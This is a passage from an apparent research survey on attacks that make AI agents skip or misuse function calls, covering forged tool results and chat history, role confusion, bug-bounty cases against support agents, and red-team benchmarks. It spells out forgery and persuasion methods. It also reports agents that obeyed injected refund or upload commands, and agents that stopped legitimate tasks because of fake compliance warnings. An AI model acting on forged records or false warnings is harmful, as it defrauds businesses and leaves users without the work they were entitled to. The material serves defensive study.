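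A probe that predicts the choice from an early layer shows that the vector there contains predictive information, but not that the model has already chosen. Gong and colleagues' probe could distinguish action verbs from analysis verbs by layer 1, but the vector that controls the call only takes shape around layers 20 to 23. An early probe may be detecting how much a request looks like a job for a tool.

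Results from other tasks are mixed. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that must act or abstain. Probes placed up to three-quarters of the way through its reasoning scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a classifier that saw only the text. Probes at the end scored 0.976. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes had some success in predicting one reasoning model's final answers, but steering had little success in changing them. The evidence supports a strong early lean in some small reasoning models on tool-use benchmarks, but it does not show that the reasoning has no effect on the decision.

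### Changing the choice with words alone

A customer can only type to the shop's model, not subtract a vector from it, so it matters whether ordinary wording has the same kind of effect in prompts that weren't chosen to show it.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a system prompt, ranging from one that made tools mandatory to one that forbade them, on six models with up to 70 billion parameters. The tasks had three levels of difficulty. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls at every level, even though the hard tasks were close to impossible without a tool. Qwen3-4B lost about 17 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy on the hard tasks, so most of the calls it dropped were probably unnecessary.

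More surprisingly, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% when the models were asked to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. In the shop example, the host's loop would send such a reply down the `else` branch and straight to the customer.

The models in that study had the information they needed. Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether a task needed a tool, and it scored between 0.89 and 0.96. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the step between recognising the need for a tool and calling it. They asked a model each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if the model got the answer wrong at least once. They then offered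 the tool. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use the calculator on 1,559 of the 2,085 arithmetic questions where it needed one, and Qwen3-8B on 140 of 578. The model's internal signals for "a tool is necessary" and "a call is coming" were often both readable, but in the last layers they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Most of the errors arose between recognising the need and making the call. A model may therefore skip a pricing call without being convinced that the call is unnecessary.

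A user may tell a model to ignore its tools for harmless reasons. In *Need help understanding function calling mixed with prompts answered without functions*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posting as William_Blackburn had given Gemini 2.0 Flash one function, which calculated an employee's monthly salary. The tool-choice setting let the model decide when to call it. When he asked for anything unrelated, such as a summary of a city, the model often replied that it could only calculate salaries. He could get a normal answer by starting the request with an instruction to ignore the declared tools. In one conversation he did this to get a dictionary definition, then asked a salary question. The model called the function as usual, so the instruction had not carried over.

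The workaround shows that a few plain words from a user can change how the model treats functions the developer has declared. But it did not suppress a call the developer needed, because the model's earlier refusals were already plain-text replies and a dictionary definition has nothing to do with salaries. Nobody in the thread tried the same words on a salary question. The cause of the original refusals is also uncertain, since another forum member could not reproduce them at first and suspected Google's library for the Go programming language.

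### How far this explains an attack

The studies plausibly explain the first condition for the attack, that the call is optional. The system prompt sets up the model's tendency to call, and the customer's message can lower it. An instruction in the system prompt to use `build_quote` for every total can make a call more likely, but the customer's text can still push down the score of the same marker.

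None of the users in these studies was hostile, though, which leaves a large gap in this account. When someone asks Qwen3-8B to discuss a piece of code, a plain-text reply is the right response. The customer who wants 80% off still wants a total, which is what `build_quote` is for, but has to get the model to give one without calling the function. Gong and colleagues changed what the user was asking for, whereas an attacker needs to keep the request the same and change the model's view of how to meet it. Measuring how often false claims achieve this would take experiments with users who lie.

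The steering results show that researchers with full access to an open model can put it into an internal state in which it stops calling tools, but they do not show that a customer could do the same by typing a message. In the τ²-Bench test, the researchers changed only the model's internals and left the conversations unchanged.

Gong and colleagues' models were also small, with 4 to 24 billion parameters. A company's assistant may well run on a much larger commercial model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Because the researchers looked only at the first token, they would count a reply that starts with text and then calls a function as having no call, even though the shop's host would run the function.

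The July study by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect a model to resist in a case like the shop's. They tried to suppress tool use in five models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B. On maths questions, which a model can often work out alone, their steering cut that model's average from 3.53 calls per question to 0.82. On questions that required up-to-date information, the average fell only from 2.08 to 1.90. The larger models generally resisted more, and all of them were harder to steer away from tools when a question required information they lacked.

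A shop's current price is that kind of answer. If the pattern holds for customers' words as well as for steering, an assistant told by a customer not to use its pricing function may refuse to answer or call the function anyway. Supplying the missing information would probably work better, for instance by stating a price and claiming that the system has already produced it, because the model would have less reason to look it up.

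## Agents that skip a step because a forged record says it is done

An attacker can also prevent a function call by making the conversation look as if the call has already happened, rather than arguing with the model as the customer in the shop example does. The model then doesn't have to break any rule to skip the call, because it is following the developer's order of steps and this one appears to be complete. Function results are just text to the model, so an attacker who can supply similar text may be able to forge one.

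### A flight without a payment

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional AI travel agent called Varda that books a $602.24 flight without anyone paying for it. Amit, a researcher at Akamai, constructed both the agent and the attack, and the article promotes Akamai's Firewall for AI as part of the defence. The article gives no success rate and doesn't name the model behind Varda, so the example illustrates a design fault but doesn't show how common it is.

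Varda is supposed to search for flights, let the customer choose one, take the payment and then issue the booking. The payment function returns a record with the amount, a status and a transaction number. The model must pass the booking function identifiers for the flight offer and the transaction.

Only the system prompt set the order of these steps. It told the model not to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record, but no code enforced that rule, and the model could look for the record only in the conversation.

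The attacker begins by using Varda normally. Its refusals reveal the rules, a genuine purchase shows what a payment record looks like, and a search supplies the identifier and price of a real flight. The attacker then types a message that imitates two entries in the conversation history. One is a payment record for exactly $602.24, with an invented transaction number. The other is a reply from Varda that acknowledges the payment and promises to go ahead with the booking. When the attacker next asks for the ticket, the model finds a payment in the conversation, treats the rule as satisfied and calls the booking function. In outline, the booking service works like this:

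```
book_flight(offer, transaction_number):
    if offer is unknown or has expired: refuse
    if transaction_number is missing or malformed: refuse
    issue the ticket
```

The service never looked up the payment. Its designers assumed that the agent had already done so, but the agent relied on a conversation that the customer could write in.

`book_flight` is better designed than the shop's `place_order`, which accepts any positive total. `book_flight` requires a transaction number, which only the payment function can legitimately supply. But a required argument guarantees only that the model will supply a value, and anyone who has seen one transaction number can invent another in the same format. Looking up the number in the payments database would have exposed the forgery.

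Amit points out that the attacker could also put the same text on a web page that Varda reads while researching a trip, instead of typing it into the chat. This would make it an indirect injection.

### How a model tells who wrote what

The conversation contains the information needed to tell a language model's own earlier output from text that an attacker supplies, so Amit's explanation that the model cannot distinguish them is too strong.

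Before a model processes a conversation, software turns it into a single run of tokens. Special markers separate the messages, and a label beside each marker gives the message's role: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool (the results of functions). In a well-built system, a customer can't type a real marker because the software converts the same characters into ordinary tokens. To identify who wrote a passage, a model only needs to find the label at the last real marker before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) notes that a two-layer network could do this.

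But training gives the model little reason to learn that method. In ordinary conversations, function results look like data and users' messages look like requests, so a model that guesses the role from the style of the text is nearly always right.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much models rely on such guesses. They wrapped passages of web text in the labels of five roles in turn, the four above and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a probe to recover the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the same passages appeared under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the vectors.

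The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. That average was 83% when the researchers removed all the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. In the last case, the probe gave the reasoning a 2% probability of coming from the user. The labels made almost no difference to how the model represented the text.

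The same thing happened with 200 real conversations on four open models. Text written in a user's style scored 76% to 88% as user text even when it was labeled as a function result. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

To test whether the user scores predict behaviour, the researchers hid a command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. The command told the agent to upload a secret file. They put this same command in 212 different frames, some of which simply declared that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The plain declarations raised the score a lot.

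Another experiment by Ye and colleagues bears on the forged reply in the Varda scenario. They gave six OpenAI models requests they would normally refuse, and added invented reasoning in the model's own style that concluded in favour of complying. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but changed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have accepted the conclusion because it sounded like their own. The researchers did not test forged replies like the one Varda's attacker typed, but the same effect may help an attacker who forges a reply in which Varda has already agreed to book.

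### Orders and facts

Model developers train their models so that when instructions conflict, the system prompt takes priority over the user, and the user over function results. Models should treat function results as information, never as instructions. Under this ranking, a customer who imitates a function result claims less authority than they already have as a user.

The forged payment record is a claim that someone has paid $602.24, not an instruction. The payment function is a much better source for that than the customer, so even a model that ranked the roles perfectly would believe the function over the customer. Training a model in the ranking therefore does not remove the incentive to forge the function's results.

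Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express a similar distinction formally. They write $I$ for the instructions and split the agent's data into two parts. $D_T$ is trusted data that the tools or the agent generate themselves, such as the name of the function that ran. $D_U$ is data that outsiders can write, such as the body of an email. The attacker adds some text, $D_A$, to the outsiders' part. In an ordinary instruction injection, the model responds almost as if that text had been among the instructions:

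$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one text is embedded in the other. In what they call agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text had been among the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

In data injection, the agent still carries out the user's task but relies on false information. Defences that look for injected instructions or a change of task therefore have little to detect. Against the strongest agent defences that Choi and colleagues tested, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%.

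In one attack, Choi and colleagues made Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI skip a function call. A developer asks a coding agent to review a change proposed by an outside contributor and merge it if it is safe. The agent should read the contributor's description, then call another function to fetch the code. The attacker writes a description that includes a fake record of that call and a harmless-looking result. The model reviews the harmless code, then merges the real change without fetching it.

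All three agents ask the developer for approval before merging, but this helped little because they also displayed reasoning that relied on the forged result, which made the merge look safe. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. This attack is the closest published match to the Varda scenario in real products, although the attacker is a third party and the victim is the user.

The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Databases and web browsers act only on punctuation that fits their syntax, so programmers protect them by escaping special characters, which marks those characters as plain text. But models often treat escaped characters as real boundaries. Across six models, Choi and colleagues' imitation boundaries worked in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON, a common format for function results, and in 33.3% to 100% of attempts on web page data. A host that only escapes what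 customers type may therefore let a forged record through.

Security researchers now treat the technique as a distinct type of attack. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, has a category for counterfeit tool results, meaning text that a model mistakes for a trusted response from a back-end service.

### Whether newer models still fall for it

Edelman and colleagues tested forged messages on recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. They built small tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and heating controls. In each task, the agent had to look something up and act on what it found. The attacker could add text to the information the agent retrieved, and used that text to imitate a new message in which the user asked for a different task.

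The genuine and forged requests came from the same pool of tasks, so a model couldn't reject a forged request just because the task looked suspicious. Agents carried out the forged request more than 95% of the time with every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, with which they did so 72.5% of the time.

The researchers also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark whose attack tasks include openly malicious ones. A model may refuse such a task whoever asks for it, so they compared how often each model obeyed the real user with how often it obeyed the forged user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks for the real user and 29.7% for the forged user. Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% and 22.0%. The test favoured the attacker because they didn't filter or escape the injected text, as a careful developer would.

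The forgeries combined wording that sounded like a user with imitation markers around it. When the researchers tested the two separately, models differed in which one fooled them. Imitation markers misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but wording hardly ever did. Wording misled GPT-5.4 more often than markers did.

More training may not solve the problem. Edelman and colleagues took Qwen3.5-27B, which imitation markers and misleading wording had each fooled completely, and trained it to resist one at a time. Training against imitation markers did not make it more resistant to misleading wording. Training against misleading wording helped slightly with some imitation markers, but not with those in the model's own format. They also built a much smaller network to study the process. Training it against misleading wording made it attend to role labels, but it didn't distinguish real markers from fake ones.

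One proposed check doesn't depend on the model recognizing the forgery. The software that runs the model has the true role of every message, so it can compare that role with the one a probe reads from the model's internal vectors and flag any disagreement. The probes separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly. A company that rents a commercial model can't install such a probe, so the model's provider would have to do it.

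Fisher, who runs a one-person company, followed up on Ye and colleagues' work by testing 42 models in just over 5,000 trials. Claude Opus 5 ignored a plain instruction inside a function result in all six trials. When Fisher surrounded the same words with imitation markers, the model obeyed in two of six trials with a generic format and in five of six with the format of a different company's model. Six trials per condition is too few for precise rates, but the pattern agrees with Edelman and colleagues' results.

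Fisher also set up a customer-support agent with a refund function and a rule that it should issue refunds only when the ticket justified them. Text in the ticket told the agent to refund $500 without asking for confirmation. Of 16 frontier models, 12 issued at least one refund, for a total of 34 refunds in 144 trials. A calm note led to a refund in 24 of 48 trials, while a version that openly told the agent to ignore the refund policy succeeded in only 9 of 48. If that holds more generally, forged records should work better than open instructions to ignore a rule, because they don't tell the model to break one.

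In Fisher's tests, a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters identified the text as a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials and obeyed it in 39 of those 62. This doesn't fit the idea that models obey only because they mistake the source. Fisher infers from the model's written reasoning that it was guessing what the tester wanted, since the test phrase in many trials was obviously artificial. Some of the measured failures may therefore come from the test situation. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the models misattributed a passage exactly when it had fooled them, so confusion about the source explains those failures better.

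Most of this work concerns text in a function result that poses as a message from the user, whereas Varda's attacker types a user message that poses as a function result. In the closest test, Ye and colleagues also placed forged reasoning in users' messages. Their results suggest that the trick can work in this direction too, but don't include a success rate for forged payments.

### When the visitor can edit the history

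The host in the Varda scenario correctly labels the attacker's message as the customer's, so the attack works only if the model gives more weight to the imitation than to the label. On some websites, however, a visitor can change the labels.

Some part of the system has to store the conversation between requests. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. They searched a public archive of web pages from August 2024 and found 10,417 sites that used these plugins. In a manual check of 200 sites, 125 had a working chatbot.

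Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation history in the visitor's browser and accepted it back with each new message without checking that it was genuine. A visitor could therefore edit the request to forge earlier chatbot messages and, in seven of the eight plugins, to add system messages.

Forging the conversation history made attacks three to eight times as successful. Kaya and colleagues tried to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt on 300 live sites using the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of sites. Adding a forged system message raised the success rate to 56%, and adding a forged assistant message raised it to 55%.

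They then tested 11 commercial models in controlled experiments, with ten runs for each combination of settings. The table gives the average success rates when the system prompt explicitly told the chatbot to stay within its role.

| Attacker's aim | Text typed as the user | Forged assistant message |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 38% |
| Get the chatbot to write code | 0% | 38% |
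| Make it send a notification of the attacker's choosing | 38% | 67% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score differently. The difference between the columns is more likely to persist, because better role perception wouldn't remove it. To the model, a forged assistant message in the history has a genuine label, so a model that read every label correctly would have even more reason to trust it.

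Kaya and colleagues forged assistant and system messages but no function results, and they didn't try to make a chatbot skip a payment or a price calculation. However, a visitor who can forge the chatbot's earlier replies could just as easily forge one that confirms a payment, and more of these chatbots now have functions worth attacking. The most popular plugin introduced function calling in February 2025. By April, 144 chatbots were using it, and 42 of them had functions written by the site's own developers, for tasks such as tracking orders.

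The plugins' administrators would have struggled to notice an attack because their dashboards didn't show the forged messages. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin, used by about half of the affected sites, had moved message handling to its own servers. The developer of the second most popular replied that some customers' workflows depended on modifying messages. That plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forgery.

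A plugin can protect the history with conventional web security. It can keep the history on a server, or it can digitally sign each genuine message with a secret key that the visitor doesn't have and reject any message whose signature is missing or wrong. Either measure stops a visitor from rewriting the history, though the visitor can still type an imitation record into the chat box.

### Support agents and identity checks

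Some of the best evidence about customer-service agents in real use comes from Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs programmes in which firms pay outsiders to report security flaws. De Ceukelaire spoke about these agents at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, in August 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends. It doesn't name most of the companies, which makes the individual cases hard to check, but the payments suggest that the firms took the reports seriously.

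In an example that closely resembles the Varda scenario, an attacker emails a company's support address and includes a fake quoted exchange in which the company approves a refund. The support software displays the quoted lines as separate messages from their apparent senders, so the agent reads an internal approval in the conversation and refunds $4,200. The software mislabels the forgery before the model sees it, as if the attacker had edited the history directly. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire use a placeholder company in the example, so it is unclear whether a real firm lost that sum.

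In another case, the function ran but returned a record that the attacker had written. The agent put the customer's offer number into a web address without checking it. The researchers supplied a file location instead of a number, which made the agent load a file they had uploaded as a profile picture and read a discount code from it. A log of function calls would have shown a normal lookup.

Few of the identity check failures involved clever conversation. Some agents accepted an email's sender address as proof of identity, although a sender can forge it. Others did verify the sender, but an email can contain more than one sender address, and the system verified one while the agent looked up the account belonging to another. In another case, the agent limited how often a customer could guess a one-time code, but writing the same email address slightly differently reset the limit.

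Automated phone lines were sometimes less secure than the same company's chat agents. In one case the researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which have at most 10,000 possible values. In most of these examples a check took place, but the agent applied its result to a different person or attempt, so they are not skipped calls in the strict sense.

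A far more damaging failure, involving an AI assistant that Meta had introduced to help people recover their Facebook and Instagram accounts, needed no forged record. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that attackers apparently asked the assistant to change the email address on someone else's account, then requested a password reset. They also disguised their location to match the owner's. Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) reports that the abuse went on for months, and Fadilpašić's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) puts the total at more than 20,000 accounts.

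Security researchers told the press that the attack worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication, but Whittaker describes the victims as people who had not turned it on. Meta fixed the fault by early June 2026 but did not explain its cause to Engadget. The assistant may have skipped an identity check that it was supposed to call, or Meta may never have given it one. Either way, the assistant could change the email address on an account without adequate proof that the person asking was the owner.

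## Experiments with false claims and false warnings

The attack in the shop example succeeds if the assistant states a total without calling `build_quote`. A simple experiment could measure how often that happens by giving a model the pricing function and an instruction to use it for every total, having some simulated customers lie and others ask honestly, and counting the totals each group received without a call. Searches found no published experiment that does this.

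In the closest work, some researchers count missing calls but include no hostile user. Cheng and colleagues, for example, gave arithmetic questions to models with a calculator. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies calls that models stop making when the developer also requires a fixed output format. Other researchers simulate users who lie, but most of them count what the agent does afterwards rather than the calls it skips.

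Skipping `build_quote` is an error of omission, while calling `place_order` with a false total is an error of commission. A test that records only the harmful call won't show whether the application skipped a check before making it.

### Talking an agent past an identity check

The closest test is in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025). It builds on τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays a service agent with a written company policy and functions that read and change a database. The researchers added a rule to the online-shop tasks requiring the agent to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action, and a function for doing so. In the resulting 30 scenarios, an attack succeeded if the agent acted without proper authentication.

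Their attacker, CRAFT, uses several language models. One reads the company's policy and picks out the rules that block the customer's request. Another plans a deception, a third lists true facts the customer should not mention, and a fourth holds the conversation. For comparison, the researchers used τ-bench's ordinary simulated customer, who has the same goal but no strategy. They ran each scenario four times.

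| Agent | Ordinary customer, per attempt | CRAFT, per attempt | CRAFT, at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 18.3% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The last column matters because a customer who gets a refusal can open a new chat. If $c$ of a scenario's $n$ runs succeeded, the chance that $k$ of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

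$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With one success in four runs, this gives 25% for a single attempt, 50% for two and 100% for four.

These rates don't exactly measure how often agents skip the call. They exclude agents that skipped the check but then did nothing sensitive, and they may include agents that called the authentication function and ignored a negative answer. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of agents working under long rulebooks, reports that agents frequently carry out a required check and then act against its result.

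Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored agents more strictly in *AgentOrca*. Their 663 tasks cover a bank, a vehicle-licensing office, a library, a healthcare service and an online market. Each action a user might request has conditions that the agent must check with particular functions. To pass, the agent must take only permitted actions, leave the database in the same state as a program that enforces the rules in code would, and call every required checking function first. Li and colleagues added the last requirement because an agent can guess the right decision without checking anything. An agent that skips a check therefore fails the task even when the omission does no harm.

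For the healthcare tasks, they also ran a version in which GPT-4o played a user who repeatedly tried to persuade the agent to do something forbidden. The pass rate fell from 81.7% to 53.0% for GPT-4o, from 51.2% to 25.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 28.1% to 17.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The persuasion may not explain the whole drop, because the ordinary version gave the agent a single request with no further conversation. The pass rate also counts failures to take required actions together with forbidden actions. Calling functions out of the required order, or not at all, was the most common error across all tasks, but that tally doesn't separate out the conversations with a persuasive user.

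*VAmoS Bench* (2026) is better suited to the question. It tests a voice agent for a fictional bank in 100 scenarios and scores whether the agent verified the caller before acting. Some scenarios put pressure on the verification step, but they belong to a larger adversarial group that also covers confidentiality, requests outside the agent's job and attempts to change its identity, so a score for the whole group would not show how often the agent skipped verification.

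### Lies that lead to a wrong call

Nakash and colleagues also tested 20 airline scenarios in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that isn't eligible. They found the forbidden calls by running an agent with no policy, comparing its calls with the correct ones, and inspecting the differences by hand. An attack succeeded if the agent made a forbidden call, so this test measures forbidden calls made rather than required calls skipped.

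With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for the ordinary customer. Emotional appeals reached 50.0%, while direct prompt injection and simple insistence each reached 47.5%. A well-known jailbreak that tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona reached 35.0%, less than the ordinary customer. Most of CRAFT's advantage came from the lie. Without the model that plans the deception, success fell to 46.6%, but removing the list of facts to withhold lowered it only to 67.5%.

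In a typical lie, the customer claims to have bought insurance and hopes that the agent won't check. The benchmark records the wrongful cancellation but not the skipped lookup that may have led to it. Skipped lookups could cause many of the wrongful actions it records.

The same GPT-4o agent gave in to the attacker in 70.0% of attempts on the airline tasks and 2.5% on the retail ones. The scenarios differ in many ways, but a rule that names one function to call first, like the shop's rule about `build_quote`, is probably easier to follow than a policy full of conditions. The comparison with the shop is limited, though, because the attacker in these tests had the company's full policy, the agents date from 2025 or earlier, and stating a false price requires less of the agent than changing an account.

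Reminding the agent of the policy before every reply helped, especially when the reminder contained only the relevant rules. Telling it that the policy outranked the customer helped little. Even with the best of these defences, the attacker's success rate under CRAFT was above 80% over four attempts.

Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, tested false claims about the functions themselves. They took 197 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of function calling, and added one sentence to a user's message with the false claim that some plausible but wrong operation would do the job. In another condition, a function's result ended with a false policy note, as might happen if a company had not updated an old tool. They tested 11 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained specifically for function calling.

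On average, the models ran the wrongly suggested function in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded confident and 27.7% when the user hedged. The false policy note had about the same effect as the hedged claim, at 27.8%. This compliance rate measures whether the model made the wrong call during that turn, but not whether it also left out the right one.

Without any false statement, the models completed 63.2% of tasks on average, and the most damaging condition for each model cut its score by an average of 16.9 points. Waqas and colleagues found that the models ran the unwanted function in 14.5% of the tasks that succeeded both with and without the false policy note, and in 57.1% of the tasks that the note turned from success to failure. In the other 43% or so of these new failures, the model failed without running that function. It may have skipped a call it needed, or the failure may be ordinary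 variation between runs.

### Which kinds of persuasion worked

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, studied customers who try to talk a company out of money. The benchmark has 100 scripts covering ten kinds of business and five persuasion techniques. Zhang turned off function calling and recorded only the model's first reply. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave in, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success for the customer.

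The benchmark tests agents that have no functions, so they can't skip a call or make a wrong one. It measures how readily a model concedes something in words, which is enough to cause trouble for a shop that only displays its assistant's replies. The table shows the success rate of each technique, adjusted for the business, model and judge.

| Technique | What the customer does | Success |
|---|---|---|
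| Payload splitting | Breaks the request into harmless-looking parts and has the model combine them | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Ends the message with a high-pressure demand | 19.3% |
| Role play | Gives the model a persona with different duties | 12.3% |
| Obfuscation | Hides the request in encoding or messy formatting | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions | 10.2% |

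The last figure is the least certain, because that technique appears as "prompt leakage" in the results section. Still, open commands to ignore the rules also did poorly in Fisher's refund tests, and they were much less successful than CRAFT's planned lies in the airline tests. Payload splitting succeeded in a similar way to the British shop's customer, although that customer built up to the discount over an hour and Zhang's had only one message.

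The type of business mattered more than the technique. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against airline support and 28% against hotel front desks. The rate was 13% to 17% for banks, car dealers and shopping hotlines, and 2% to 6% for healthcare, housing and second-hand marketplaces. Newer models were not always more resistant. Attacks succeeded most often against DeepSeek v3.2 (26.5%) and GPT-5 (22.5%), compared with 8.5% for the older GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. Two of the models also served as judges, but both ranked the techniques in the same order.

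### False warnings that stop legitimate work

A false claim can also make an agent do too little. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested whether a fake warning could stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. The tasks came from AgentAbstain, a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and has a genuine reason not to act on the other.

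Xiao took tasks in which the agent should act and added an urgent "compliance hold" notice to a document, note or description that the agent would read during the task. The company's own records still showed no problem. The notice said that it came from an unauthenticated outside inbox and that nobody had checked it against a compliance register. The agent should therefore have finished the task, after checking the records if necessary.

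The warning could reach the agent in 51 of the 63 suitable pairs. The other 12 used interfaces that discard free text, such as a simulated retail order system that accepts only fixed fields. Xiao then counted the pairs in which an agent completed the clean task but failed when the warning was added.

| Model | Original prompt | Prompt urging caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
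| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

The cautious prompt told the agent to look for any sign of risk before a consequential action, and to stop and report if it found one. An agent that followed this exactly would also have to stop for the fake notice, so some of the increase comes from following instructions. A developer testing Gemini 3 Flash without an attacker could easily miss the problem, because the model completed 96% of the clean tasks under either prompt. GPT-5.4's clean score fell from 88% to 71%, which suggests that caution also made it worse at ordinary work.

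The agents sometimes noticed the evidence. In one transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro pointed out that the banner contradicted the file's metadata, which listed the file as approved with no restrictions. It then treated the banner as authoritative and stopped.

These are the clearest omissions in any of the studies, but the agent skips the task itself, such as publishing a document, rather than a safety check that comes before it. Xiao calls this an availability attack. Similarly, a fake notice that the shop's price list is under review might make the assistant refuse to quote. The shop would lose a sale, but the customer would not get the £86.40 price.

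A smaller experiment tested whether the agents understood real risks. In each of its seven pairs, a document was under a genuine legal hold. One version announced the hold in capital letters and forbade any use of the document, while the other gave only the facts, such as the case number and the subpoena. DeepSeek V4 Pro always stopped after the capitalized warning and never after the factual version. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of runs with the warning and 48% with the facts alone, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and 14%. Acting despite the hold is an error of commission, so the wording of a notice could push the same model into either kind of error.

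Only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant, and it disappeared when Xiao repeated the test on publishing tasks. The loud version also contained an explicit prohibition that the factual one lacked, so the models may have been responding to the prohibition rather than the alarming language.

### Checking where a warning came from

Xiao's remedy, Verify-Before-Abstain, labels each record with how far its source can be trusted, and the prompt tells the agent not to stop merely because a low-trust source says so. The agent must first look for support in an official record, a checking tool or the content itself. If it finds any, it stops and escalates, even if the source is unreliable. Otherwise it goes ahead.

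The next table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed with the fake warning present.

| Tasks | Model | Original prompt | Cautious prompt | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document analysis (15) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing (16) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
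| | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

The source check outperformed the cautious prompt every time, but it improved much less on the original prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained on both sets of tasks, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse on publishing. Each set has only 15 or 16 tasks, so one task is worth more than 6 points and most of these gaps amount to one or two tasks. The main lesson for developers may be to avoid the cautious prompt.

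The check still worked fairly well when Xiao forged the fake warning's label to claim the highest level of trust. In document analysis, the agents stopped in 0% to 20% of tasks, about as often as with honest labels, because they compared the warning with the official records. Forged labels did more harm on the publishing tasks, where they raised Gemini 3 Flash's stopping rate from 25% to 38%. When Xiao altered the official records as well, the agents in document analysis stopped at least 93% of the time. They were right to stop, since the records now showed a hold, but the check is reliable only if the records are accurate.

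Xiao acknowledges other limits. The experiment supplied the trust labels, so it does not show how a real system would establish where text came from. Getting agents to finish more work also did not reliably protect secrets. On seven publishing tasks with confidential content, GPT-5.4 leaked it in three cases with the source check and two without, although the other two models leaked less. Most conditions had one run per task, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies, including its own.

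Under the same rule, if a customer said that a manager had approved 80% off, the assistant would ignore the claim unless the shop's records contained the approval. But the assistant has to call a function to check the records, and a customer who can talk it out of calling `build_quote` might talk it out of that call too.

### Excuses in place of a lookup

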